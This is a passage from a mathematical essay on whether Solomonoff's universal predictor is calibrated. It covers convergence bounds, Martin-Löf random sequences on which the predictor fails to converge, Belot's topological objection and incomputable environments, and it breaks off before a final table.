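The first part, y − p, is due to chance, and even a forecaster who knew μ would have the same gap. Dawid's theorem applies with Π = μ, treating the environment as its own forecaster, so with probability one under μ, the average of y − p over any infinite selection tends to zero. The second part, p − q, is due to M's incomplete learning. By Solomonoff's theorem, p − q tends to zero with probability one under μ, so its average over any infinite selection also tends to zero. The average of y − q over the selected bits therefore tends to zero, which is what calibration requires.

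The selection rule can use anything determined by the earlier bits, including M's own forecasts, and it does not have to be computable. Each row of the calibration table is therefore a valid check, even though no program can determine which bits belong in it. With probability one under μ, M passes this check for every bin that its forecasts fall into infinitely often.

This remains true when a bin has a boundary at exactly the value that M's forecasts approach. If μ is a fair coin, the forecasts approach 1/2, and some may be 0.5000001 while others are 0.4999999. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) tests forecasters with rules that combine a condition on the earlier bits with one of two bins, forecasts below 1/2 and forecasts of 1/2 or more. With a fair coin, the tiny differences between forecasts cannot line up with the outcomes in the long run, because each forecast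 depends only on earlier flips, which carry no information about the next one. Half of the bits in each bin are therefore 1s in the long run, if both bins keep filling up. In Foster and Hart's example, by contrast, the differences between forecasts just above and just below 30% do line up with the outcomes. M would also fail the test if it rained exactly when M's forecast was below 50%, but no program can produce such weather, because it would have to compute whether M's forecast is below one half.

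The rules must be fixed before the flips, however. For any sequence a fair coin produces, some list of positions contains only its 1s. The rule "select the positions on this list" satisfies the timing condition because it does not use the flips, yet M fails the check. But we could identify that list only after seeing the flips. For any infinite list written down beforehand, the probability that every selected bit is a 1 is zero. M passes any countable set of checks with probability one, because countably many exceptions of probability zero still have total probability zero. This includes the checks for all rules that a program can apply to the earlier bits and M's forecasts, since those rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

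### How quickly the gap closes

Solomonoff's bound on the squared errors also limits how slowly the learning part of the average gap shrinks. The absolute value of an average of n numbers is at most the square root of the average of their squares. If S is the sum of (p − q)² over the whole infinite sequence, the learning part over n selected forecasts is therefore at most √(S/n) in absolute value. For an environment with K(μ) = 100, the expected value of S is at most about 34.7, leaving out the constant as before, so the expected size of the learning part is at most about √(34.7/n). The chance part has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n).

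| Selected forecasts | Learning part: expected size, at most | Chance part: standard deviation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.589 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.0005 |

The first column counts only the selected forecasts, so a rule that selects every thousandth bit needs ten million bits of data to reach the second row of the table. A bin that has received only 100 forecasts could still be badly calibrated, however long the predictor has run.

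Hutter's sharper guarantee implies that S stays below 79.3 in more than 99% of runs. In those runs, the learning part is at most 0.089 after 10,000 selected forecasts and 0.009 after a million. Since S is one number for the whole run, these limits hold for every selection at once, including one made after seeing the data. The selection rule has to be fixed in advance only for the chance part.

The worst case in the table occurs when all the errors fall on the selected bits, in the same direction and with equal size. With S = 34.7, M would be off by 0.059 on each of the first 10,000 selected forecasts. Those errors would use up the entire limit on the squared error, so all later forecasts would have to be exact. After a million selected forecasts, the learning part would fall to 0.0006, about the same as the chance part. After 100 million, it would be 0.000006, roughly a tenth of the chance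 part.

In every run with a finite S, the learning part likewise eventually becomes small compared with 1/√n, because the errors beyond a late enough point add almost nothing to S. If the true probabilities of the selected bits stay away from 0 and 1, the chance part stays close to 1/√n in size. M's table is then much closer to the table of a forecaster who knew μ than either is to perfect calibration. But as with the convergence theorem, this can take arbitrarily long, because a large error can come very late.

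### Sequences that a program prints

If μ gives all its probability to one sequence, the chance part is zero and a stronger bound applies. M never gives the correct next bit a probability of one, because some program always prints the string so far followed by the other bit. The shortfall is one minus M's probability for the correct bit.

If M gives the correct bit probability a, the shortfall 1 − a is at most −ln a, M's log loss on that bit. For a sequence that a 100-bit program prints, M's total log loss is at most 100 ln 2, or about 69, so the total shortfall over the entire infinite sequence is also at most about 69. Hutter proves this for mixtures in general. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the corresponding upper bound for M, which is K ln 2 plus a constant, where K is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program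 that prints the sequence.

The result is stronger than the bound on squared errors because it limits the errors themselves. Over a million selected bits, the number of 1s can differ from the sum of M's forecasts by at most 69, an average gap of 0.00007. In a random environment of the same complexity, the expected learning part can be as large as 0.006 (see the table above), or a difference of about 5,900.

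After the last forecast that gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, every forecast favors the correct bit but gives it a probability below 1. The later bits with forecasts close to 1 are all 1s, so their frequency of 1s is slightly above the average forecast. M is therefore slightly underconfident from then on. It can be overconfident earlier, as it is just before the first 0 in the sequence of 10^100 ones followed by zeros.

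Bins away from 0 and 1 receive only finitely many forecasts. Any forecast between 0.1 and 0.9 has a shortfall of at least 0.1, so a sequence with a 100-bit program allows at most 693 of them. Suppose the sequence is 111… and exactly 20 forecasts, with an average of 0.65, fall between 0.6 and 0.7 before M becomes more confident. All 20 are followed by a 1, so this row of the table shows a frequency of 1.00 against a forecast of 0.65. These figures never change, because the bin receives no more forecasts.

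Theorems about long-run calibration don't cover such a row because they apply only to bins that receive infinitely many forecasts. The calibration score includes it, but with a weight that shrinks as data accumulate. After a million bits, the row contributes 0.00002 × 0.35², or about 0.000002. Within that row, however, M's forecasts of about 65% were far too cautious on this sequence.

### Forecasts about the whole future

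Convergence of the next-bit forecasts does not determine what a predictor expects further ahead. After n ones in a row, Laplace's rule assigns probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) to the next m bits all being 1. After a million ones, the rule makes the next 1 almost certain but gives only about a one-half chance that the next million bits are all 1s. The probability it assigns to ones forever is zero, however large n is.

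M, by contrast, eventually gives probability close to 1 to the entire rest of a computable sequence. The probability it gives to the first t bits falls as t grows, but by dominance it can't drop below a fixed positive number, so it approaches some limit c greater than zero. The probability of a continuation, given the first t bits, is the probability of the longer string divided by that of the shorter one. As Hutter points out, both approach c, so their ratio approaches 1, however long the continuation is.

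David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. Suppose μ generates the data and Q is the predictor's distribution. If every event that has probability zero under Q also has probability zero under μ, a condition called absolute continuity, then Q merges to μ. *Compatible measures and merging* (1996) defines merging to mean that, with probability one under μ, the two distributions' predictions of future events become close as information arrives. Blackwell and Dubins proved a strong form of merging, in which the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any future event, however far ahead, tends to zero.

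Normalised M satisfies the condition for every computable μ. Dominance on strings carries over to events, so M gives every event at least a fixed positive fraction of its probability under μ, and gives zero only to events that have probability zero under μ. M's probabilities therefore approach the true ones for events such as "at least 600 of the next 1,000 bits will be 1" and "the long-run frequency of 1s is exactly 0.7". If the data come from a coin with bias 0.7, M's probability for the second event approaches one. Laplace's rule always gives that event probability zero, because it spreads its weight evenly over all biases and leaves none for any single value.

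The theorem holds under a weaker condition than dominance. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) describes an environment where each bit is 1 with probability 2/3 until the first 0 appears, after which the bits are fair coin flips. A predictor that always forecasts one half does not dominate this environment, because the probability it assigns to a run of t ones is only (3/4)^t of the true probability, and this fraction has no positive lower bound. But with probability one a 0 eventually appears, and from then on the predictor's forecasts are exactly right. The predictor therefore merges even though dominance fails on the sequence 111…, which has probability zero.

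We can also test the calibration of forecasts that look several bits ahead, if each resolves within a fixed number of bits. Suppose each bit records one day's weather, and each day M assigns a probability to there being at least three rainy days in the next seven. Neighbouring forecasts overlap, so their outcomes are correlated. But if we take every seventh forecast, each one resolves before the next begins, and Dawid's argument applies. The whole series consists of seven such subseries, so it is calibrated too.

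Without a fixed limit on how far ahead the forecasts look, calibration can fail even for a forecaster who knows μ. Suppose the bits are fair coin flips, and each day's forecast is for the next day whose number is a power of two. From day 512 to day 1,023, the forecaster makes 512 forecasts of one half, all for the flip on day 1,024. About half of all the forecasts made so far therefore share a single outcome. The frequency of 1s, counted once per forecast, never settles at one half, although each forecast was the true probability. M's distant forecasts agree with those of μ in the limit, but we cannot check them by comparing them with these frequencies.

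### From calibration back to accuracy

So far the argument has gone from accuracy to calibration. *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging* (Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1999) shows that the connection also holds in the other direction, because notions of merging and notions of calibration are fully equivalent. Merging concerns the distance between forecasts and true probabilities, which nobody can observe. The equivalence makes it possible in principle to judge merging by checking calibration, which depends on observed frequencies.

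If a next-bit predictor passes every selection rule with probability one, its forecasts must converge to the true probabilities. Suppose they do not converge. Then, with some positive probability, the errors exceed some fixed amount infinitely often in the same direction. For example, the true probability might be more than 0.05 above the forecast infinitely often. The rule "select a bit whenever its probability under μ is more than 0.05 above the forecast" then selects infinitely many bits. By Dawid's theorem, the frequency of 1s among these bits matches their average true probability in the long run, so it stays at least 0.05 above the average forecast and the predictor fails the check. A well-calibrated table without further selection does not ensure convergence.

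The rule in this argument uses μ, which the tester may not know. If μ is computable, the tester can instead use a separate rule for every computable environment ν. Each rule selects the bits to which ν assigns a probability more than 0.05 above the forecast, and similar rules cover smaller thresholds and errors in the other direction. Since μ is one of these environments, the rule from the argument is included. There are countably many rules, so M passes all of them at once with probability one.

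Weaker kinds of learning correspond to weaker calibration tests. *Compatible measures and merging* introduces almost weak merging, which concerns only events in the near future and allows exceptions at times that make up a vanishing share of the whole. For example, a predictor might forecast fair coin flips correctly except at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it always gives 1 a probability of 100%. Only 20 of the first million positions are powers of two. V'yugin divides the total gap on the selected bits by the number of all bits so far, so the effect of these errors on the average tends to zero. Dawid divides by the number of selected bits, so if the test selects only the powers of two, the average gap stays near 0.5. M passes both tests because its errors tend to zero as the sequence continues, even at rare positions like these.

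Kadane pointed out that all such tests are difficult to use in practice because they concern limits, and no finite record can contradict a statement about a limit. For M, the bound on the squared errors partly overcomes this difficulty because it relates the size of an observed gap to the complexity of the source. Suppose someone could calculate M and found an average gap of 0.1 over a million forecasts, selected by a rule fixed in advance. Chance would rarely account for more than 0.002 of the gap. The learning part would then be at least 0.098, and the sum of squared errors at least 1,000,000 × 0.098², or about 9,600. Hutter's guarantee for single runs, again leaving out the constant, gives such a result a probability below 1% in any environment that a program of fewer than about 13,800 bits can compute. The tester would have strong evidence against every computable source simpler than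 that, but could not conclude that the source is incomputable.

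## Exceptional sequences of probability zero

The convergence theorem holds with probability one under μ, so M's forecasts may still fail to converge to μ's on a set of sequences with total probability zero. For example, if μ is a fair coin, the sequence 000… has probability zero, and on it M's probability that the next bit is 1 approaches 0 instead of one half. This exception is harmless because 000… does not look like coin flips. A failure on a sequence that passes every algorithmic test of randomness for coin flips would be more worrying.

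### Martin-Löf randomness

Martin-Löf defined such sequences in 1966. In his definition, a test is a program that produces a list of finite strings for each k = 1, 2, 3, .... The probability under μ that a sequence begins with a string from list k must be at most 2^(−k). A sequence fails the test if, for every k, it begins with a string from list k. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, gives the example of sequences that have a 0 in every third place. A fair coin produces 0s in the first k of those places with probability 2^(−k), so list k can contain the strings that have 0s there.

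A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every such test. The sequences that fail a given test have probability zero, and there are countably many tests, so the random sequences have probability one. No program can print a sequence that is random for the fair coin, because the same program could supply the first k bits of its output as list k of a test, and the sequence would fail that test.

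Leonid Levin found an equivalent criterion that uses M. A sequence is random for μ exactly when there is a constant c such that M(x) ≤ c · μ(x) for every prefix x of the sequence. Dominance gives the lower bound M(x) ≥ w · μ(x) for some fixed w > 0. On a random sequence, the ratio M(x)/μ(x) therefore stays between w and c, and M's total log loss stays within a constant of the loss of a forecaster who knows μ. When μ is the fair coin, the ratio grows without limit on the sequence 000….

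Each new bit multiplies this ratio by M's probability for the bit divided by μ's. If the ratio approaches a limit, M's probabilities for the bits that occur must approach μ's. But a bounded ratio could alternate between 1/2 and 1 forever without approaching a limit. Hutter noticed that a standard textbook proof of convergence on all random sequences had assumed a limit without proving that one exists, and he reopened the question in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* (2003).

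He also showed that dominance alone could not answer the question. His example was a mixture of two coins, which land 1 with probability 1/4 and 1/2. On a suitable sequence with about 37% ones, neither coin's likelihood ever far exceeds the other's. If we put this mixture in place of M in Levin's criterion, the sequence counts as random for both coins, but the mixture's forecasts cannot approach both 1/4 and 1/2. This problem does not arise for a mixture over all fractional biases between 0 and 1. Any answer for M therefore had to depend on which hypotheses M contains.

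### Hutter and Muchnik's sequence

Hutter and Muchnik (2007) gave a partly negative answer in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*. They constructed a sequence α that is random for the fair coin, and a universal M whose forecasts on α do not approach one half.

The construction defines α one bit at a time. Let x be the first n − 1 bits. If M(x0) is at most 2^(−n), the nth bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Suppose, for example, that M(0) = 0.55. This is more than 1/2, so the first bit is 1. Since M(0) and M(1) sum to at most 1, M(1) is at most 0.45. If M(10) is 0.20, which is less than 1/4, the second bit is 0.

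This rule keeps M's probability for the first n bits at or below 2^(−n), the fair coin's probability for them. If M gives the first n−1 bits probability at most 2^(−(n−1)), the two continuations cannot both have probability above 2^(−n), and the rule picks one with probability at most 2^(−n). Levin's criterion therefore holds with c = 1, so α is random.

No program can print α, but a program can approximate it from below. The program computes rising lower bounds for M and applies the rule to them. Whenever its approximation changes, the leftmost bit that changes goes from 0 to 1, so the approximations only move forward in dictionary order. The program can therefore eventually confirm that a given sequence comes before α, but it can never confirm that one comes after.

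This one-sided knowledge is enough to define a lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, where ν(x) is the probability that fair coin flips produce a sequence that starts with x and comes before α. Whenever the data so far agree with α and α's next bit is 0, any continuation with a 1 in that place comes after α, so ν gives the 1 a probability of zero and predicts the 0 with certainty.

Hutter and Muchnik mix ν with an ordinary universal M:

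M′(x) = (1 − γ) ν(x) + γ M(x).

M′ is also universal, since it contains a fixed fraction of M. With γ = 1/9, M′ assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to each 0 in α that is followed by a 1. Such 0s occupy a quarter of all positions in a random sequence, so the forecasts never settle at one half. The data do not eliminate ν, because the probability it assigns to the string so far keeps returning to at least half of the coin's.

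A second proof in the same paper mixes an arbitrarily small amount of another semimeasure into M, but it shows only that either M or the altered version fails, not which one. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) therefore still listed it as possible that some universal M converges on every random sequence.

### Calibration on the same sequence

Calibration is a weaker requirement than convergence, so it might still hold on α. The papers on these sequences do not discuss whether it does, and no published result appears to settle the question for every M. But a short calculation shows that calibration fails badly for M′ with a small γ.

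The calculation starts with ν alone. Let u be the part of α after the next bit, read as a binary fraction (1000… gives u = 0.5). If the next bit of α is 0, ν forecasts a 1 with probability 0. If the next bit is 1, every sequence that continues with 0 comes before α, but only a fraction u of those that continue with 1 do, so the forecast for 1 is u/(1 + u), which is always below one half. Because α is random, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of u/(1 + u) is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307. Averaged over all bits, ν's forecast for 1 is about 0.15, although half of the bits are 1s.

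Now take M′ with γ = 0.01 and normalise it. M's share of the mixture can change the forecasts only to a limited extent, because M's probability for the data never exceeds the coin's. The long-run averages satisfy these limits:

| Next bit of α | Share of all bits | Average forecast for 1, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Either | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The forecasts average at most 20%, but 50% of the bits are 1s. This comparison uses every bit, so it does not depend on the choice of bins. Smooth tests also detect the error. In an ordinary calibration table, at least 90% of the bits in the row for forecasts from 0.2 to 0.5 are 1s.

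Even so, these forecasts are no worse overall than always forecasting one half. On the 0s, ν has no log loss. On the 1s its average loss is 2 ln 2, so its average over all bits is ln 2, the same as the fair coin's. The forecasts contain much information about the next bit, but their numerical values are wrong. A gambler who could see the forecasts of M′ would do very well by betting on a 1 whenever they fell between 0.2 and 0.5. This is consistent with the randomness of α because no program can compute those forecasts.

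M′ is a legitimate Solomonoff predictor, since Wood and colleagues showed that every universal mixture corresponds to some universal machine. But the machine for M′ is peculiar because it assigns 99% of its starting weight to a hypothesis built around α.

### Every universal mixture

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, prove that every universal mixture, whatever its weights, fails to converge on some sequence that is random for the fair coin. Choosing an ordinary machine therefore does not avoid the problem. Their proof again uses α, now built from the mixture being examined.

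Their easier theorem concerns the probability that M loses at each step. It uses a semimeasure that equals M on strings consistent with the rule for α, but gives zero to any string with a 1 where the rule requires a 0. This semimeasure is lower semicomputable, so M includes it with positive weight. Wherever α has a 0, the semimeasure loses all the probability that M gives to a 1. M's raw forecasts for 0 and 1 then sum to at most 1 − δ, for a fixed δ > 0, so they cannot both approach one half.

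Their harder theorem shows that M's raw probability for the bit that actually occurs does not approach one half either. If it did, long initial segments of α would have descriptions noticeably shorter than the segments themselves, which is impossible for a random sequence.

Both theorems concern M before normalisation, which removes the loss of probability. But the easier one also implies that the forecasts of normalised M on α do not converge to one half. By dominance, raw M gives the first n bits of α a probability of at least w · 2^(−n). Normalising multiplies this by at least 1/(1 − δ) for each 0, and about half of the bits are 0s. In the long run, the average log loss of normalised M on α is therefore lower than the fair coin's by at least δ/2 per bit. This would be impossible if the forecasts converged to one half, because the average loss would then approach the coin's.

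Although normalised M departs from one half on α, it has a lower log loss there than someone who knows that the source is a fair coin. An incomputable rule determines α, and normalised M, which is also incomputable, captures part of the regularity.

Every universal M also fails an unusual calibration check on its own α. The check selects the next bit whenever M(x0) ≤ 2^(−n), which is the rule used to construct α. This rule uses only earlier bits and selects exactly the 0s, but M gives a 1 a probability of at least w/2 at each of them. The coin's forecast of one half fails the same check by a wider margin, so this is poor evidence against M in particular. It remains unclear whether every normalised M fails checks that the coin's forecasts pass, as M′ does when the check covers all bits.

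Saarinen extends these results from the fair coin to computable environments in which the probability of the next bit always stays between ε and 1 − ε, for some fixed ε > 0. Examples are a coin with bias 0.7 and an environment whose probabilities alternate between 0.2 and 0.6. For each such environment μ, Saarinen builds a universal M that fails to converge on some sequence random for μ. The construction compares M(x0) with μ(x0) instead of 2^(−n). He also proves that the raw forecasts of every universal mixture fail on such a sequence because of lost probability. He leaves open whether a mixture's raw probability for the bit that occurs must also fail, but the log-loss argument above also applies to his environments and covers the normalised forecasts.

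Saarinen calls these sequences adversarial because their construction uses the predictor they defeat, and suggests that their practical importance depends on how often such data occur. If a computable environment generates the data, they occur with probability zero. A physical process that reliably followed α would have to carry out a rule that no program can carry out.

### Random sequences on which convergence holds

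A stricter definition of randomness removes the exceptions. A sequence is 2-random if it also passes every test that a program could generate given the answers to the halting problem, which is the question of which programs eventually stop. Lattimore and Hutter cite Kenshi Miyabe's 2011 theorem that every universal M converges on every sequence that is 2-random for the fair coin. A program with those answers could print α, so α is not 2-random. The 2-random sequences still have total probability one.

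Density randomness lies between the two definitions. Miyabe, André Nies and Jing Zhang study it in *Using Almost-Everywhere Theorems from Analysis to Study Randomness* (2016). It can be defined with martingales, which represent a gambler's capital in a fair game. A Martin-Löf random sequence is density random if every lower semicomputable martingale approaches a finite limit along it. Dividing ν by the coin's probabilities gives such a martingale. Its value along α is the remaining binary fraction, which keeps varying between 0 and 1 without approaching a limit, so α is not density random.

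This rules out the hypothesis that Hutter and Muchnik used, but it does not immediately show that M converges on all density random sequences. Since M can lose probability at any step, dividing M by the coin's probabilities gives only a supermartingale, the capital of a gambler who may also throw money away. Lattimore and Hutter leave open which randomness notions between Martin-Löf randomness and 2-randomness are enough for convergence.

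Another remedy is to change the predictor. Hutter and Muchnik construct a lower semicomputable mixture W that converges on every random sequence of every computable environment, including sequences on which M does not converge. W includes all computable measures, along with some hypotheses that behave almost like measures up to a certain length and assign zero to all longer strings. It leaves out ν, which belongs to neither group, so W is not universal over the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Lattimore and Hutter note that its speed of convergence is unknown. Hutter and Muchnik do bound the total error of a related mixture over the computable measures alone, but the bound grows doubly exponentially with the complexity of the environment. M has a much better guarantee on average, since the corresponding bound on its expected error is proportional to K(μ).

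### Belot's objection

All these exceptions are small when measured by probability. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot measures size by topology instead, and failure is then typical. A property is topologically typical if it follows from a countable list of requirements, where any starting string can be extended by a finite block of bits that guarantees a given requirement, whatever bits follow. The sequences with such a property form a residual set, and the rest form a meagre set.

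For example, if we add 99,000 zeros to any string of 1,000 bits, at most 1% of the bits are 1s. If we then add 9.9 million ones, at least 99% are 1s. Since we can do this after any string, sequences whose frequency of 1s swings between 0 and 1 forever are topologically typical. A fair coin produces such sequences with probability zero. The sequences that are Martin-Löf random for a fair coin, including α, all belong to the meagre set on which the frequency converges.

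Belot applies this to a Bayesian who estimates the probability of some hypothesis about the whole sequence. By a standard theorem, she is certain that this probability will converge to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. Suppose she is also open-minded, meaning that after any data some continuation would push the probability above one half and another would push it below. Then the probability crosses one half infinitely often on a residual set of sequences. She is certain that she will avoid this failure, even though it is topologically typical. Belot objects to a theory of rationality that requires such confidence, which he calls "orgulity", an old word for pride.

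Belot's companion paper, *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), proves a similar result for forecasts. A short argument shows why. After any string of N bits, add 99N more, choosing a 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and a 0 otherwise. At least half of the new bits have forecasts on the same side of one half, and each of those forecasts is wrong by at least 0.5 in the same direction. Even if all the earlier errors went the other way, the average gap for forecasts on that side would exceed 0.4. We can repeat this after any later string, so for a typical sequence in Belot's sense, the gap exceeds 0.4 infinitely often.

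The argument shows that no predictor can be calibrated on more than a meagre set of sequences. It applies to normalised M, to Laplace's rule and to a forecaster who knows the true environment, so it gives no reason to prefer any other predictor to M.

Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that convergence results should be read as claims about large but finite amounts of data. A Bayesian can then assign high probability, but not certainty, to being close to the truth after enough observations. Hutter's limit on M's total error in a single run applies to finite data too, because it also limits the errors in every finite part of the run, with a small probability that they exceed it. The topological argument has no comparable finite version, because every finite string can continue into a sequence where calibration holds and into one where it fails.

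Adam Elga's reply, *Bayesian Humility* (2016), questions the theorem's assumption of countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Certainty of convergence depends on this rule, which some Bayesians accept only for finitely many events. Those Bayesians can agree with normalised M about every finite string and still give a positive probability to never converging. This answers Belot's charge that Bayesians must be certain they will converge, but it does not make the forecasts more accurate.

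Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues (2018) argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that Belot's standard is self-defeating. A prior that gave probability zero to every meagre set would have to give probability one to the frequency of 1s swinging between 0 and 1 forever, which is too extreme an opinion about the data to count as modest. Their objection is persuasive against using topology as a guide to what to expect, because a set can be residual even if no source is likely to produce its members.

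However, the fact that M's failures have probability zero under μ is reassuring only to someone who accepts that a computable μ generates the data.

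## Environments that no program describes

Suppose now that no computable environment generates the data. The source might be a coin whose bias no program can calculate, or a process that reacts to M's own forecasts. The convergence theorem does not cover such data, but one inequality from its proof still holds, because it applies to every string whatever its source. (M again stands for normalised M.)

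### Log loss on every sequence

In the convergence proof, μ in the inequality ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + C was the true environment. But every environment is also a predictor, so μ can also be any computable predictor we compare with M. On every string, M's total log loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) ln 2 + C. If μ has a 100-bit program, M's extra loss is at most about 69 nats, leaving out the constant, even after it has predicted a trillion bits.

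Sterkenburg compares this guarantee with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, and tried to show instead that it succeeds whenever any method does. The prediction methods that people can develop are plausibly all computable, even though nature may not be. If so, M does about as well as any method we could use, with no assumption about the source of the data. But Sterkenburg points out that M is incomputable, so it is not itself one of those methods.

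A predictor can also have a low total loss and be poorly calibrated. Suppose that at each step M gives one of the two bits a probability of 80%, but that bit appears only 66% of the time. Compared with a predictor that always forecasts one half, M's loss is 0.47 lower when that bit appears and 0.92 higher when it does not. These differences nearly cancel on average, so the two predictors have about the same total loss, even though M is overconfident by 14 percentage points.

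Replacing each 80% with 66% would correct M's overconfidence and lower the loss by about 0.053 per bit. But the corrected predictor has to find out which bit M favours before it can forecast, and no program can do this for every string. The guarantee covers only computable rivals, so it doesn't limit how much the corrected version can beat M by. If a 200-bit program could make the correction, its advantage over M could never exceed about 139, so M's overconfidence could last for only about 2,600 bits.

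Sterkenburg gives a short proof that a program cannot even approximate M's forecasts from below. Suppose it could. Another program could then print 1s until the lower bound on the forecast for a 1 rose above one half, print a single 0, and start again. Each wait would end, because M's forecast for a 1 approaches one during an unbroken run of 1s. The printed sequence would be computable, yet M would give each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below one half, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

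Such errors can last forever, as they do when the specially built mixture M′ predicts the random sequence α. Correcting them would reduce log loss by a fixed amount per bit, but no computable predictor beats M′ on α by more than a constant in total log loss.

### A coin with an incomputable bias

One of the simplest incomputable environments is a coin that lands 1 with probability r, where the flips are independent and no program can generate the digits of r. Almost every possible bias is incomputable, since there are only countably many programs. A participant in an online discussion asked whether M's forecasts approach r for such a coin.

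M contains no hypothesis with exactly this bias, but it does contain Laplace's rule. Hutter gives the probability that this rule assigns to a whole string with n₁ ones and n₀ zeros, where n = n₁ + n₀:

n₁! n₀! / (n + 1)!

For 110, this is 2/24, or 1/12, which is also the product of the rule's three successive probabilities, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4.

A coin of any bias gives the same probability to every string with n₁ ones and n₀ zeros. There are n!/(n₁! n₀!) such strings, and their probabilities sum to at most one, so each has a probability of at most n₁! n₀!/n!. This is n + 1 times what Laplace's rule gives. On every string, the total log loss of Laplace's rule therefore exceeds that of a forecaster who knows r by at most ln(n + 1). M's loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant, so M's excess over the informed forecaster is at most

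ln(n + 1) + K(Laplace's rule) ln 2 + C.

Pinsker's inequality now works as before. The expected sum of M's squared errors over the first n bits is at most half this amount, so the average squared error falls roughly as (log n)/n. If Laplace's rule has a 100-bit program and we leave out C, the limits are:

| Bits | Expected sum of squared errors, at most | Average squared error, at most | Square root of the average |
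|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38.1 | 0.038 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 41.6 | 0.000042 | 0.0064 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 45.0 | 0.000000045 | 0.0002 |

Unlike in a computable environment, the limit on the sum keeps rising, though very slowly.

This is enough for most calibration checks. The proof of Hutter's guarantee for single runs also works here, and shows that in more than 99% of runs the sum of squared errors stays below S = ln(n + 1) + 79 at every n. If a rule selects m of the first n bits, the learning part of the average gap is again at most √(S/m). For a rule that selects every thousandth bit, or a row of the calibration table that receives a fixed share of the forecasts, m grows in proportion to n and the gap shrinks to zero. For a rule that selects only the positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the bound never becomes useful, because m and S both grow as the logarithm of n. This rule selects 20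 of the first million bits, where S is about 93.

### Single forecasts for this coin

The bound on the total squared error grows without limit, so it does not force the individual errors toward zero. Leike proves that M's forecasts for such a coin are right on average, though they may be wrong at a vanishing fraction of positions. His proof uses coins with rational biases arbitrarily close to r, all of which M dominates.

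He also gives an example in which the log loss grows slowly despite large errors. A source prints only 1s. A predictor is certain of every 1 except at infinitely many widely spaced positions, where it gives 1 a probability of one half and so is wrong by one half. Each of these positions adds ln 2 to its log loss, so the total grows as slowly as we like if the positions are far enough apart.

For almost every r, a short argument rules this out for M. Laplace's rule is a computable environment that draws a bias uniformly from between 0 and 1, then flips a coin with that bias forever. By the convergence theorem, M's forecasts approach those of Laplace's rule with probability one in this environment, and the forecasts of Laplace's rule approach the bias. M's forecasts must therefore approach r with probability one for every r outside some set of total length zero. The computable biases also have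 total length zero, so the result covers nearly all the incomputable ones. Exceptions may exist, and no published proof appears to settle whether they do. Laplace's rule has no exceptions, by the law of large numbers, so this simple counting rule has a stronger proven guarantee than M for these sources.

Forecasts about the whole future are worse. In a computable environment, M's probability for the correct long-run frequency approaches one. But *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) points out that a sequence has at most one long-run frequency, so the events "the frequency is r" for different r are mutually exclusive. Any predictor, including M, can therefore give positive probability to only countably many of them, and it can never learn the rest.

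Leike's claim that M gives this event probability zero for every incomputable r is too strong. One exception is the halting probability Ω, the chance that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. Ω is incomputable, but a program can generate fractions that rise toward it and print longer and longer blocks of bits in which the share of 1s follows those fractions. The frequency of 1s in this sequence approaches Ω, and M gives the sequence positive probability because a program prints it.

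### The sequence that reverses M's forecasts

Unlike a coin flip, the next bit can depend on M's forecast. Suppose it is always the bit that M considers less likely, so it is 0 if M's forecast for a 1 is one half or more, and 1 otherwise. This rule determines a single sequence, which no program can print. Leike, who credits the construction to Shane Legg, uses it to show that no predictor can learn to predict everything. We can work out how M's forecasts behave on this sequence from two comparisons.

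Comparing M with a fair-coin predictor shows that M's forecasts approach one half. M gives each bit that occurs a probability of 1/2 − e, where e is zero or positive and varies from bit to bit. Its log loss on that bit is −ln(1/2 − e), which is at least ln 2 + 2e. The fair coin's loss is always ln 2, so M's loss is higher by at least 2e on every bit. But M's total loss can never exceed the fair coin's by more than a constant. If M gives every string at least 2^(−20) of the fair coin's probability, the constant is 20 ln 2, or about 13.9, and the sum of all the deviations e over the infinite sequence is at most about 6.9. At most 69 forecasts can therefore lie outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. In the mailing-list discussion *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, Ebtekar (2022) gives a similar argument that the forecasts converge to one half.

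Laplace's rule shows that the frequency of 1s also approaches one half. If the frequency were to stay at 60%, Laplace's rule would notice and would lose about 0.02 less per bit than the fair coin. M would have to keep up with it, but M's loss on this sequence is always at least ln 2 per bit. More exactly, the frequency f after n bits satisfies

2(f − 1/2)² ≤ (ln(n + 1) + K(Laplace's rule) ln 2 + C)/n.

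With the same figures as in the table for the coin, f is within 0.0064 of one half after a million bits.

The sequence is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin by Levin's criterion, because M gives its first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n). M's forecasts converge to one half on this sequence, unlike on α, but the tiny remaining deviations are always in the wrong direction.

A sharp test can detect those deviations. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, describes a very weak standard called high-low calibration, which uses just two bins, divided at one half. On the reversing sequence, M's table approaches the following values:

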